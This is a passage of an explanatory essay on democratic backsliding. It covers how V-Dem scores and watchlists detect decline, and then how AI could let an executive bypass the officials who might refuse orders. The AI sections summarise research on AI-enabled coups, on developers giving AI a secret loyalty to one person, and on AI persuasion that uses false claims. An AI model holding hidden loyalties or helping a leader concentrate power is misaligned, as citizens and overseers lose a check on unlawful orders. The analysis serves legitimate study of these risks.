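European Democracy Hub lists independent court leaders and a professional military among the factors that affect whether resistance succeeds. Both mattered in Brazil. But courts are usually independent where a leader has lacked the votes or the time to capture them, so it is hard to tell how much the judges themselves contribute. Courts can be better protected in advance. In 2024 Germany wrote the size of its constitutional court and the judges' 12-year terms into the constitution, so changing them now takes a two-thirds vote in parliament. That would hinder a government like PiS's in Poland,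 which lacked a two-thirds majority, but not one like Fidesz's in Hungary, which had one.

The incumbent's own mistakes may matter as much as anything the opposition does. Capacity4dev's *U-turns*, an EU website's summary of the V-Dem brief, reports that only 11 percent of declines in democracies since 1900 stopped short of breakdown, and that in those cases the leader had typically made a serious error, such as mismanaging the economy. This is partly hindsight, because any leader who loses power will appear to have made mistakes. Hungary's inflation, for example, would get little attention if Orbán had won again.

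Opposition mistakes are also more dangerous in some countries than in others. *Democracy's Surprising Resilience* (Levitsky and Way 2023) attributes the survival of most democracies founded between 1975 and 2000 to economic development, urbanization, and the difficulty of sustaining authoritarian rule. If Levitsky and Way are right, a leader who governs badly in a fairly rich, urban country will struggle to stay in power, and the opposition's main task is to survive until then.

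## How backsliding is measured and how early it can be detected

On average, recovery begins about five years after decline does, so a warning that takes four years leaves little time to act. Carolina Plescia, a political scientist interviewed for the University of Vienna's *The third wave of autocratisation*, stresses early action because decline is much harder to reverse once institutions have been damaged. Most claims about which countries are declining, and since when, rely on V-Dem's scores, so how soon a warning comes depends on how V-Dem produces those scores.

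### From expert answers to a score

V-Dem asks experts about things that official statistics can't measure, such as whether a government obeys court rulings it dislikes. It aims for five experts per question for each country and year (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026, *V-Dem Methodology v16*). Most are academics, and about two thirds are citizens or residents of the country they rate. They usually choose from categories numbered 0 to 4, each described in words, and report how confident they are in their answer.

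Experts don't all use the rating categories in the same way. Suppose two experts rate the independence of the same court for twenty years, and one always answers a category lower than the other. V-Dem's statistical model, which comes from educational testing, treats both experts' answers as imperfect signs of one underlying level. It estimates where each expert draws the lines between categories, so it would attribute the constant gap to one expert being stricter. It also estimates each expert's reliability and gives less weight to those whose answers move out of step with everyone else's.

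Experts' ratings can be compared directly within a country but not between countries, because most experts rate only one. V-Dem therefore pays several hundred of them to rate a second country, and asks experts everywhere to rate the same invented cases. Of the personal traits V-Dem checked, such as sex, age and education, only country of origin consistently predicted the ratings, with experts judging their own countries more harshly.

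Factor analysis, which extracts what related ratings have in common, then combines groups of the model's estimates into component scores from 0 to 1. Five of these components (free expression, free association, clean elections, elected officials and suffrage) make up the Electoral Democracy Index (EDI). Half of the EDI is a weighted average of the five, and the other half is their product, so a very low score on any one of them pulls the whole index down.

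The Liberal Democracy Index (LDI) adds the checks on the executive. If P is the EDI and C is the average of three further components (legislative constraints, judicial constraints, and civil liberties with equality before the law), then

LDI = 0.25 P^1.585 + 0.25 C + 0.5 P^1.585 C

The exponent makes a country with an EDI of 0.5 and perfect checks score exactly 0.5. For the United States in 2025, P was 0.74 and the three components were 0.61, 0.84 and 0.82, so C was 0.76. The formula gives 0.58, while the published score is 0.57. The two differ because of rounding and because V-Dem runs the formula on hundreds of plausible values and takes the median.

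Each V-Dem score comes with a range that has a 68 percent chance of containing the true value. V-Dem calls a change between two years significant when their ranges do not overlap. This test is looser than the 95 percent standard common in social science. If the errors in the two years were independent and equally large, the ranges would fail to overlap about 16 percent of the time even if nothing had changed. The true figure is likely to be lower because the same experts tend to rate both years, so the errors are probably not independent.

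### When a decline becomes an episode

V-Dem lists a country as an autocratizer only once its Electoral Democracy Index (EDI) has lost a total of 0.1 within several years, counting from a year in which it dropped by more than 0.01. V-Dem then dates the start of the episode back to the year the fall began. Nord and colleagues treat a loss under 0.05 as noise, call one between 0.05 and 0.1 a "near miss", and put a country on a watchlist at 0.075.

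A country that lost 0.022 a year would become a near miss in the third year, join the watchlist in the fourth and count as an autocratizer in the fifth. V-Dem publishes each year's data the following March, which delays detection by a few more months. A country that lost 0.009 a year would never start the count, although it would be down 0.09 after a decade.

The threshold is deliberately high because random error in the ratings would otherwise put stable countries on the list. V-Dem also recalculates past scores every year with new experts and data, which can take a country off the list. Sierra Leone and Sudan were on the list in 2025 but were just below the threshold a year later. The count for 2021, by contrast, has risen since V-Dem first published it.

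The rule has a more serious weakness in detecting executive aggrandizement. Like the count of U-turns, it uses the EDI, which leaves out courts and the legislature. Suppose a country has an EDI of 0.85 and scores 0.9 on each of the three components in C. If the government captures the courts and judicial constraints fall to 0.3, the LDI drops from 0.77 to 0.64. The EDI doesn't change, so the rule would record an episode only if the government also restricted speech, parties or elections.

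Elections add a further delay. Most of the questions behind the clean elections score, such as whether there was violence or fraud, concern a particular vote, so experts can answer them only when a vote takes place. V-Dem dates the answers to election day and keeps the score until the next election. Hungary's 2011 election law could therefore affect most of that score only from 2014, although the law was public immediately. The first V-Dem ratings of the November 2026 American midterms are not due until March 2027.

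### Have the experts grown gloomier?

V-Dem's model corrects for experts who are stricter than their colleagues, but it can do much less when all of their standards change together. If all five experts on a country became stricter in the same year, they would still agree with one another, and the score would fall as though the country had got worse. The invented cases that experts also rate could reveal such a shift, but only if comparable experts rated the same cases in different years.

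In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2023) looked at indicators that need little judgement, such as how often incumbents lose elections and how many journalists are killed, and found little sign of global decline over the previous decade. Expert scores showed more decline. Little and Meng thought at least some of this gap arose because constant news about the death of democracy had made experts more pessimistic. They could not rule out that leaders had switched to methods that simple counts miss, so that the world was backsliding only in ways that take judgement to detect, but they said the evidence did not justify that claim.

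V-Dem researchers replied that the answer depends on what one means by democracy, and that countable indicators have their own errors and biases. *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, by Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, used only easily observed facts to predict scores on the expert-based indices. The predicted scores declined, but the decline began later and was milder than in some of the published indices.

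*Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct test. In 2024, 334 V-Dem experts, about a fifth of those eligible, answered a short extra survey. Of these, 88 percent thought global democracy had declined over the past decade, and those who were gloomier about the world were also gloomier about their own country. To find out whether one view caused the other, the researchers randomly assigned about half of the experts to answer about the world first and the rest to answer about their own country first.

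They also asked about the quality of restaurants, which should have nothing to do with democracy. On a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial improvement), the results were:

| Trend in the expert's own country | Asked about own country first | Asked about the world first | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.04 (−0.11 to 0.02) |
| Restaurants | 0.71 | 0.63 | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.02) |

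Thinking about global democracy made experts more pessimistic about restaurants, but the effect on their view of democracy at home could have been chance. Marquardt and colleagues, several of whom help to run V-Dem, take this as evidence that experts keep their view of global democracy separate from their judgment of democracy at home, the subject they know. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the interval for democracy includes −0.08, so the experiment cannot exclude an effect as large as the one on restaurants. Changing the order of two questions also exposes experts to much less pessimism than ten years of headlines.

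They then compared the survey answers with how the same experts had rated their countries in 2012 and 2023. Views about the country predicted the ratings better than views about the world. Marquardt and colleagues estimated that if the experts had been as optimistic about the world as they were pessimistic, the typical change in a rating would have been +0.04 instead of −0.03, on a scale whose extremes are 1 point apart. They call this effect minor, but the average change these experts recorded on the same indicators was also −0.03, so pessimism could account for a good part of the average decline if the link is causal. The link may equally run the other way, because experts who see their own country declining may conclude that the world is too.

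Pessimism of this size cannot explain Hungary's fall of 0.45 or the American fall of 0.22. The dispute is about the world average, and V-Dem's own leaders are cautious about it. In a commentary in the 2026 report, four of the project's five principal investigators called some of the report's conclusions overstated. Between 2024 and 2025 the average LDI fell only from 0.374 to 0.372, and the change was not statistically significant in 175 of 179 countries. The more alarming figures weight countries by population, which gives India and the United States heavy influence. By that measure democracy has fallen 30 percent from its peak, compared with 10 percent when every country counts equally.

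The commentary also partly reconciles the two sides. In countries that still hold regular elections, the average quality of those elections has been flat for a decade, much as Little and Meng found. Freedom of expression and association declined first, and the number of countries with elected rulers fell later, mainly because of coups.

Counting election losses is a poor way to detect subtle erosion. Orbán won in 2014, 2018 and 2022, as popular leaders do in healthy democracies, and by this measure his loss in 2026 would count as proof that Hungarian democracy had been working. Expert ratings can pick up a packed court or frightened editors, but a small change in the ratings might come from the experts rather than the country. Crasnow (2025), in *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science*, distinguishes three aspects of objectivity in this dispute, which is a reason not to assume that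 measures based on counting are fairer. For a single country, the ratings are most convincing when they fall by a lot and the experts can point to the laws and events that explain the fall.

### How well the watchlist worked

V-Dem declared ten new autocratizers in 2026. The table lists the last year before each decline began, the number of years from then to the 2025 data that triggered the declaration, and whether V-Dem had flagged the country in its 2025 edition.

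| Country | Last year before the decline | Years to declaration | Flagged a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatia | 2012 | 13 | Near miss |
| Cambodia | 2015 | 10 | No |
| Togo | 2016 | 9 | Watchlist |
| United Kingdom | 2020 | 5 | No |
| Italy | 2021 | 4 | Near miss |
| Madagascar | 2022 | 3 | Watchlist |
| Slovakia | 2022 | 3 | Watchlist |
| Slovenia | 2022 | 3 | Watchlist |
| Kuwait | 2023 | 2 | No |
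| United States | 2023 | 2 | No |

The watchlist included four of the ten cases, and two more narrowly missed it. Half of the ten had been declining for at least four years, about the length of a parliamentary term.

The list missed Kuwait and the United States because it depends on accumulated losses, and their scores fell too fast. The American EDI dropped from 0.84 to 0.74 in a single year. The 2025 edition, subtitled "Democracy Trumped?", had already expressed concern about the United States, although its rule had not flagged the country. Cambodia's absence from the list is harder to explain, because its losses were small every year and it should have passed through the near-miss range first. The most likely explanation is that V-Dem revised its earlier scores.

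The watchlist also has false alarms, at least in the short run. Cyprus, Namibia and Russia were on it in 2025 and are still there. At least seven countries were on the 2025 list, and four of them became autocratizers within a year, which is a good record for a warning system. The near misses are much less informative. Nord and colleagues count 24 of them in the 2026 edition, and if the previous year's list was about as long, the two that became autocratizers were fewer than one in ten.

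Five of the eight countries now on the watchlist are democracies: Bulgaria, Cyprus, Namibia, Portugal and Vanuatu. Vanuatu had the second-largest one-year fall, after the United States.

### Forecasts and false alarms

The watchlist only projects declines that have already begun. Forecasting models are designed to identify countries at risk before a decline starts, using features such as regime type, income and recent unrest. The best known came from the Political Instability Task Force, a group of scholars funded by the US government. In 2010 the group reported that its model could distinguish countries heading for civil war or democratic collapse from stable ones two years ahead, with more than 80 percent accuracy.

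Accuracy of that kind still allows many false alarms when the event is rare. Of the 179 countries V-Dem covers, 45 were already on its list of autocratizers in 2025, and ten of the other 134 joined it. A model that flagged 80 percent of those ten and wrongly flagged 20 percent of the remaining 124 would have named 8 countries correctly and about 25 incorrectly, so about three out of four alarms would have been false. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 5 percent would leave about 6 false alarms and 8 correct ones, but few models can do that without missing more of the real cases.

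Forecasts of gradual erosion are also harder to check than forecasts of coups, which either happen or don't. Erosion has to be checked against an index that may move years later and may then be revised. Even after an episode is identified, its outcome is uncertain. *Episodes of regime transformation*, by Maerz, Edgell and colleagues, identifies 680 episodes of movement toward democracy or autocracy between 1900 and 2019. *A Framework for Understanding Regime Transformation*, an earlier version of that work, reports that only about 32 percent of them led to a change of regime.

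### What to watch besides scores

Laws are public once a parliament passes them, so a monitor who reads them can detect backsliding years before it shows in an index. By the end of 2011, Fidesz had rewritten the rules for Hungary's Constitutional Court and its elections, but Freedom House kept rating the country "Free" until 2019.

Each of these changes also has an innocent explanation, and a monitor that ignores it will soon lose credibility. It helps to decide in advance what evidence would distinguish backsliding from the innocent explanation.

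| Change | Innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| New rules for nominating judges | Parties could not agree on candidates | Can one party now fill every seat alone? |
| More seats on the top court | Too many cases | Do the new judges go where the backlog is? |
| Lower retirement age | Same rules as for other workers | Who chooses the replacements, and how soon? |
| Narrower jurisdiction | Too many trivial complaints | Can anyone still challenge a law that has no individual victim? |
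| Refusal to publish or obey a ruling | The court sat unlawfully | Does the government accept any other court's answer? |
| New election law | Simpler rules, stabler governments | Who would have won the last election under it? |

Several of these checks need only arithmetic or a phone call. Human Rights Watch asked Venezuela's top judges about their workload, and researchers applied the 2006 votes to Hungary's new districts.

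How rules combine matters more than how many items they meet on a checklist, as Scheppele's "Frankenstate" argument implies. After each new law, a monitor could ask what the government can now do without anyone being able to stop it, then identify the other rules that make this possible. It should also watch how a new power is first used, which in Turkey in 2010 revealed more than the text of the reform.

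Such a list can err in both directions, as Hungary and the United States have shown since 2025. Péter Magyar's government has ended the terms of a president and four constitutional judges, so a simple count would produce as many warnings as it did in Orbán's first year. Distinguishing the repair of institutions from their capture requires judging which checks were working beforehand, which reintroduces the subjectivity that Little and Meng object to.

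Most of the table would have stayed blank for the United States, because the president hardly needed new laws. A list based on Hungary and Poland needs at least one more entry, on whether the legislature still uses its powers. V-Dem's experts did detect that Congress was using its powers less, but their score was published fourteen months after Trump took office.

### Who warned and who acted

Surveys can be faster than annual indices. Bright Line Watch, a group of American political scientists, regularly asks hundreds of colleagues to rate US democracy from 0 to 100. The average fell from 67 after the November 2024 election to 55 in February 2025, more than a year before V-Dem published its own figure. The objection to V-Dem's ratings also applies to the survey, perhaps more strongly, because the profession leans left and the question is very general. V-Dem's later and more detailed ratings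 pointed the same way, but nobody was obliged to respond to either measure.

The EU monitors its members more formally, through an annual report on the rule of law in every member state that the European Commission has published since 2020. It covers courts, corruption, the media and other checks. The early editions detailed the problems in Hungary and Poland, but only after the capture had already happened. By then Orbán had been in office for ten years and PiS had controlled Poland's constitutional court for more than three.

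The main obstacle in Hungary was political, not a lack of information. The Venice Commission objected to the cardinal laws in June 2011, before the new constitution had taken effect. The European Parliament waited until September 2018 to open proceedings under Article 7 of the EU treaty, which can end in the loss of a country's voting rights. Every other member government must agree to that penalty, and Poland and Hungary had promised to protect each other. The first measure that cost Orbán serious money came in December 2022, eleven and a half years after the Venice Commission's opinion.

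The EU's quickest success, the 2018 emergency order over Poland's Supreme Court, depended on one law that the European Commission could challenge in court, not on an index or an annual report.

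## How AI could replace the people an executive depends on

A leader cannot govern alone. Other people have to draft the decrees, make the arrests, search the files and write the evening news, and any of them can refuse, stall or talk to a journalist. The former heads of Brazil's army and air force testified that they had refused to join the plot for which a court later convicted Jair Bolsonaro. In Poland, Małgorzata Gersdorf kept coming to work at the Supreme Court after a new law cut her term short. No constitution mentions this check, and indices and lists of warning signs largely miss it because they track laws and institutions.

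An executive depends on people who might refuse to carry out orders. Some researchers argue that artificial intelligence (AI) could remove this check by doing their work.

### Why states have needed people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives two reasons why states serve their citizens. The visible reason is that people vote. The other is that states need people to pay taxes, staff the police and the army, and apply the law. Even a dictatorship needs guards, which limits how badly it can treat the families they come from. States that needed educated workers and willing soldiers had a reason to offer schooling and political rights in return.

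AI could weaken each of these ties. If software did most of the work in an economy, the state could live on taxes from AI companies' profits and would lose less by neglecting its citizens. Surveillance systems and autonomous weapons could replace officers who might disobey. Software could also draft and interpret laws, leaving fewer people who understand them. Governments would have ordinary reasons to adopt these systems, such as lower costs and competition with other states. The ties could weaken without anyone planning it, even while elections continue.

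Kulveit and colleagues cite as evidence "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income and tend to be less responsive to citizens they don't have to tax. Venezuela fits that description, but Hungary, Poland and Turkey all depended on their taxpayers, and their governments captured the constitutional courts anyway. Needing people's money and labour may still limit how badly a government treats them.

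Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) is about people who deliberately use AI to take power. In the interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025), Davidson describes three routes. Plotters could subvert an existing army that relies on AI, a private group could build its own AI-controlled force, or, in a form of executive aggrandizement, an elected leader could use AI to dismantle checks and balances. He also worries that developers could give an AI system a secret loyalty to one person, which others would find hard to detect.

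The possibility that soldiers and officials will refuse orders is an informal check that works best against a sudden seizure of power and worst against gradual erosion like Hungary's. In Seoul in December 2024, soldiers had to decide within hours how hard to push against legislators, and everyone could see what was at stake. Under gradual erosion, officials make thousands of small decisions, most of them lawful, and a clerk who processes a dismissal under a valid decree has few grounds to refuse.

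### Rozenshtein's five mechanisms

Alan Rozenshtein, a University of Minnesota law professor who once worked in the US Justice Department, gives the most detailed account of how AI could replace the people an elected president depends on. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) describes five mechanisms. Four expand what a president can do, and the fifth tightens his control over the people who do it. Rozenshtein thinks existing constitutional doctrine allows all five and that current or nearly current technology is good enough for them.

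Emergency powers used to be limited because emergencies ended. Rozenshtein argues that AI lets foreign attackers probe power grids and banks constantly, so the threat never passes. In his example, an attack is over in 48 hours, but the government keeps the network monitoring and payment screening it set up in response.

Leaders have prolonged emergency powers without AI, though. The United States had more than 40 continuing emergencies when Rozenshtein spoke, and Orbán ruled by decree for years. Rozenshtein also relies on courts deferring to presidents in emergencies. But one of his examples was the statute behind Trump's tariffs, and four months later the Supreme Court ruled that it authorized no tariffs.

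**Total enforcement.** American officials can't pursue every breach of thousands of criminal statutes, so they choose which ones to pursue. Congress set harsh penalties assuming that prosecutors would save them for serious cases. If software could identify everyone who had overstayed a visa and write the enforcement orders, a president could argue that his duty to see the laws faithfully executed required him to act against all of them. Punishment would then be much harsher overall than Congress intended, without any change in the law.

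Even after software finds a violation, each case still needs officers, lawyers, a hearing and perhaps a jail cell. Punishing every violation would also hurt the president's own supporters, and leaders who weaken checks on their power have preferred to enforce laws selectively, as Venezuela's government did with its fines on newspapers. The greater danger is software that finds some violation by almost anyone and lets an official choose whom to pursue.

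AI could help a president dominate public information by producing a different message for every citizen at almost no cost. The First Amendment does not restrict the government's own speech, so cost has been the main limit on official messaging. Rozenshtein imagines a scandal in 2027 in which a parent in Ohio reads that the congressional investigation threatens police funding, alongside invented crime statistics, while the law student next door reads that it is a partisan witch hunt. Leaked documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy describe a system that monitors millions of posts a day and writes personalized replies. A president's use of this strategy would depend on two things outside the president's control: whether platforms agree to bury news of the congressional hearings, and whether the messages change people's minds.

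The law professor Ashley Deeks calls secret national security AI a "double black box", because even a system's designers can't fully explain its decisions and official secrecy hides its operation from outsiders. In Rozenshtein's scenario, a foreign system probes the electricity grid at 3:47 in the morning, and by 3:50 an American system has disabled the attacker's military networks. An officer learns of this at 3:51, the president at breakfast, and congressional leaders from television.

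The president in this story has also lost control of the operation, so it is an odd example of growing presidential power. Somebody had to write the standing orders the system followed, and Congress could ask to see them before any attack. None of the leaders in the five main cases captured domestic institutions through operations of this kind.

**Central control of the bureaucracy.** The federal government has nearly three million employees, and no president can know what most of them are doing. Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, would sit in the Oval Office giving orders and nothing would happen. Rozenshtein imagines a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, trained on everything a president has said and signed. Agencies would run each memo past it, and its answers would in effect serve as the president's opinion, even on matters the president had never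 considered, such as wetlands permits and organic food labels. The president would then have in practice the control over the executive branch that unitary executive theory provides in law. The Supreme Court moved further towards that theory in June 2026.

A model's predictions of what a president wants would often be guesses. A president's speeches about energy don't settle which wetlands permits to grant, so whoever trained and corrected the model would gain much of the power. Courts can also set aside agency decisions that lack good reasons, and a prediction of the president's wishes is not a good reason. Still, of the five mechanisms, this one does the most to remove the check that officials provide, and it would make the other four easier to use.

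### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence that AI helps a government control people comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with almost three million government contracts, including about 28,000 between security agencies and facial-recognition companies.

When unrest in a prefecture (a city or region below the level of a province) rose by one standard deviation, local police purchases of this technology rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. This does not show whether the technology worked, because the places that bought more of it would have had more protests later anyway.

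The economists therefore predicted how much unrest the weather would bring to each place, using data on thunder, rain, visibility and similar conditions and on whether people were protesting elsewhere in China that day. When this prediction rose by one standard deviation, unrest rose by 0.92 standard deviations in a prefecture with an average stock of police AI and by 0.69, about a quarter less, where the stock was one standard deviation larger. AI that hospitals, schools and banks had bought had no such effect, so the result probably does not reflect richer or better-run local governments. The estimate is not very precise. It falls just short of the usual 5 percent significance threshold in the simplest version and passes it in the version with all the controls.

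A year after buying the technology, police forces hired fewer people, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This roughly fits the argument from dependence, because the state needed fewer officers on the street who might disobey. But the study did not measure disobedience, and Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI. China also had no independent courts or competitive elections before it adopted the technology, so it is not a case of democratic backsliding.

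The finding matters for democracies mainly because it bears on protest. Poland's president, Andrzej Duda, vetoed two court bills in 2017 after demonstrations, and protests drove Sri Lanka's president from office in 2022. People might hesitate to join a protest if police could identify everyone in the crowd.

### AI in the US government

Rozenshtein's example of central control is the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting team. In early 2025 an email offered federal employees the chance to resign with delayed effect. By his account, DOGE used Llama 2, a language model made by Meta, to review and classify the replies. Meta could not have stopped this, because anyone can run Llama on their own computers. DOGE later asked employees to list what they had done that week and used AI to help judge whether their work was essential.

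Rozenshtein infers that software able to sort jobs could also score tone, loyalty or dissent. That seems right, but he gives no evidence that DOGE used software this way, or that anyone lost a job because of the software's output. Two decades earlier, Venezuela's government used an ordinary database, Maisanta, to screen people politically. Maisanta needed a list of people who had signed a petition, but a language model could infer opinions from routine emails, though it would sometimes be wrong.

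The Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, published an inventory of federal AI use on 14 April 2026. According to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026), it lists 3,611 uses at 56 agencies in 2025, and agencies had deployed or were piloting 1,818 of them. Agencies must report their uses under several laws and executive instructions, including an April 2025 memo, as Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) explains.

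The growth rate of reported federal AI uses is uncertain because sources disagree on the 2024 total. Global Government Forum puts it at 1,757, which makes the increase 105 percent. CDO Magazine's *Federal Agencies Report 3600+ AI Use Cases as Adoption Accelerates* (2026) puts it at 2,133, which would make the increase 69 percent. Part of the increase comes from NASA, which listed 425 uses after reporting about 18 the year before. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings researcher, told FedScoop that besides NASA's contribution, the overall rise probably reflected both better reporting and new uses.

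AI uses in law enforcement matter more here than those in space research. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* counts 170 law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, 54 percent of the department's listed AI uses, and 86 at the Department of Homeland Security, 36 percent of its list. According to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*, the Justice Department says its list is incomplete because the law requires it to withhold some information.

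An inventory counts a tool that summarizes documents and a tool that selects suspects as one use each, without recording how many decisions each affects or whether an official can overrule it. The figures therefore show that AI has spread widely through the government, but not that it has replaced people who would have said no. If agencies use software to do the work of the employees who left in 2025, a president will lose less from mass dismissals than before.

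### How well AI persuades

Information dominance, as Rozenshtein describes it, requires AI that can change political opinions, and AI has done so in experiments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. Participants rated a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics and had paid time to prepare. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a non-political chat, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did.

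AI's persuasive advantage over human debaters seems to come from volume. AI wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones, and both were about equally persuasive, so a government would lose little persuasive power by lying, at least within a single conversation.

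*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

All these participants had agreed to take part, and the conversations in the debating study typically lasted 14 minutes. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to what a government might do in secret. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

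| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Equivalent on a yes-or-no question (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |

Persuasion also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

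If a government got a tenth of voters to have one open conversation, and each conversation had the 21-point effect, opinion would shift by about 2 points overall. If that shift faded as the effect did in the debating study, about 0.3 points would remain some months later. This estimate combines two studies with different questions, so it is rough, but it suggests that a campaign would have to repeat its conversations or hold them just before the vote.

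Covert persuasion could reach everyone who uses a chatbot, but its effect is small. Even a one-point shift can matter, since it would have reversed Poland's 2025 presidential election. But the government would need the chatbot companies' cooperation, and changing people's preferences about economic policy may not change their votes.

Little evidence on AI persuasion comes from outside experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for signs that AI was persuading people on a large scale and found none, although campaigns and intelligence agencies can already use the models used in experiments. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) offers a reason, predicting that most people will go on consuming little political news whatever AI produces. Hungary's experience also supports caution about AI's persuasive power. Fidesz dominated the media for more than a decade,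 yet Magyar beat it by going from village to village.

### Whose help each step needed

In the cases of executive aggrandizement, leaders needed particular people to cooperate at each step, and AI could replace some of them much more easily than others.

| Step | Who had to cooperate | What AI could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Winning a majority | Voters | Cheaper campaigning, with effects that fade |
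| Packing a court | Legislators, and lawyers willing to serve | Draft bills and background checks on candidates, but no votes |
| Changing election law | Legislators, and whoever draws the districts | More precise maps, but no votes |
| Punishing opponents | Police, prosecutors, tax inspectors, judges, clerks | Much of the searching, sorting and watching |
| Staying after losing an election | Soldiers, police and election officials | Surveillance now, and armed force if governments automate it |

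Leaders often lacked the votes they needed. Orbán's 2016 amendment on migrants failed by two votes, PiS never had enough votes to amend Poland's constitution, and Bukele had to win the legislature before he could replace El Salvador's constitutional court. AI could not have cast the missing votes. Drafting laws was rarely the obstacle, since Fidesz wrote a constitution and dozens of cardinal laws without AI.

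Courts also need judges, who by law must be people. PiS had to find lawyers willing to take disputed seats and a president willing to swear them in. AI could search a candidate's old rulings for signs of independence, which might help a leader avoid appointing judges who would later rule against the leader. But Trump's three Supreme Court appointees had long public records, and two of them still voted against his tariffs.

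The argument that AI could replace the people an executive depends on is strongest for punishing opponents. Turkish prosecutors built cases on who had used a particular messaging app. Language models could read the messages themselves, for everyone who works for a city or a ministry. In Venezuela, a sympathetic clerk could have ignored an applicant's record in Maisanta, a database that showed who had signed the petition to recall Chávez, but if software ranked the applicants, no clerk would be there to do so.

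Unlike the leaders in the other cases, Trump needed few legislative votes, and much of what still limits him is whether officials will carry out his orders. The objection that AI can't supply those votes therefore has less force in the United States. The central control Rozenshtein describes would help a president in Trump's position much more than it would have helped Orbán, who already had a disciplined party and loyal officials.

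Refusal to cooperate has also mattered when a leader lost an election. American officials resisted Trump's pressure in 2020, and Brazil's commanders would not help Bolsonaro, but Venezuela's security forces stayed loyal in 2024 and Maduro kept the presidency. A leader whose surveillance and weapons no longer depended on willing officers would have a better chance of staying in power after a defeat, as Maduro did. A seizure of power like the one Davidson fears could then follow gradual erosion, as one did in Venezuela in 2017.

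Officials do not always protect democracy when they obstruct a government. Voters elect governments to carry out policies, so an official who stalls a lawful policy thwarts the voters' choice. Trump's supporters make this complaint about the federal bureaucracy, and Tusk's coalition could make it about the appointees it inherited. AI that overcame such resistance would be as useful to Tusk or Magyar as to the leaders they replaced. But democracy needs officials who can refuse unlawful orders, and an AI system that carried out every instruction would not refuse them.

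### AI in the hands of the checks

The institutions that limit an executive can use AI too. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a handbook of 34 chapters, several of which propose tools for citizens and public debate. One chapter describes an assistant that checks facts, summarizes public comments and finds contradictions in arguments. Another suggests that AI could translate official language into plain words and help people without political training turn their experience into arguments that officials recognize. These tools are mostly meant to improve discussion, and they would do little for a court whose judges had lost their jobs.

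AI could more directly help legislators, auditors and journalists who have to read what a government produces. When Fidesz rushed laws through parliament, opponents had little time to work out how the new rules fitted together. A small opposition party could have a model compare a new bill with every existing statute overnight and list what the government could do under them combined. Lawyers would still have to check the answer, but they would know where to look. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that cheap AI persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals.

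Even if its overseers also use AI, the executive keeps an advantage because it holds the records. A president's AI systems can use tax files, police databases and internal emails, while an auditor or legislative committee has to ask for them. The inspectors general whom Trump dismissed had a legal right to examine their agencies' records.

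## Keeping checks on an executive that governs with AI

Rozenshtein ended his lecture on presidential AI with a list of remedies, though he admitted he was more certain of the problem than of the solutions. Most would give someone outside the president's control a chance to refuse, or at least to see what the executive is doing.

### Authorization and expiry dates

Congress could bar agencies from deploying any high-capability AI system it has not authorized. An agency that wanted software to find everyone who had overstayed a visa would first have to describe the software to legislators. Opponents could then organize around a single proposal and vote, which they usually cannot do when change is gradual. Congress would enforce the rule by withholding funds, and courts would enforce it when people harmed by an unauthorized system sued.

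A president could veto a law requiring congressional authorization, so Congress would probably have to attach it to a spending bill he needed. He could then argue that a system fell below the threshold or, as Trump did with tariffs, that an older statute already covered it. He could also classify the system. In Hungary, Fidesz's majority would have voted for whatever Orbán asked. Authorization works best where the executive lacks a loyal majority, as in the United States from January 2027.

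Rozenshtein also suggests that emergency declarations should lapse after 30 or 60 days unless Congress renews them. Hungary had a stricter 15-day limit on emergency decrees, but parliament bypassed it in 2020 with a single open-ended extension. An expiry rule therefore needs to ban open-ended renewals. It also has to cover software used in the emergency, because a monitoring network can keep running after the emergency ends. A stricter law would end the software contract and require agencies to delete the data unless legislators voted to keep them. The executive could still move the system into a permanent programme before the deadline, and auditors would struggle to prove that nobody had kept a copy of the data.

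### Inspectors, experts and human reviewers

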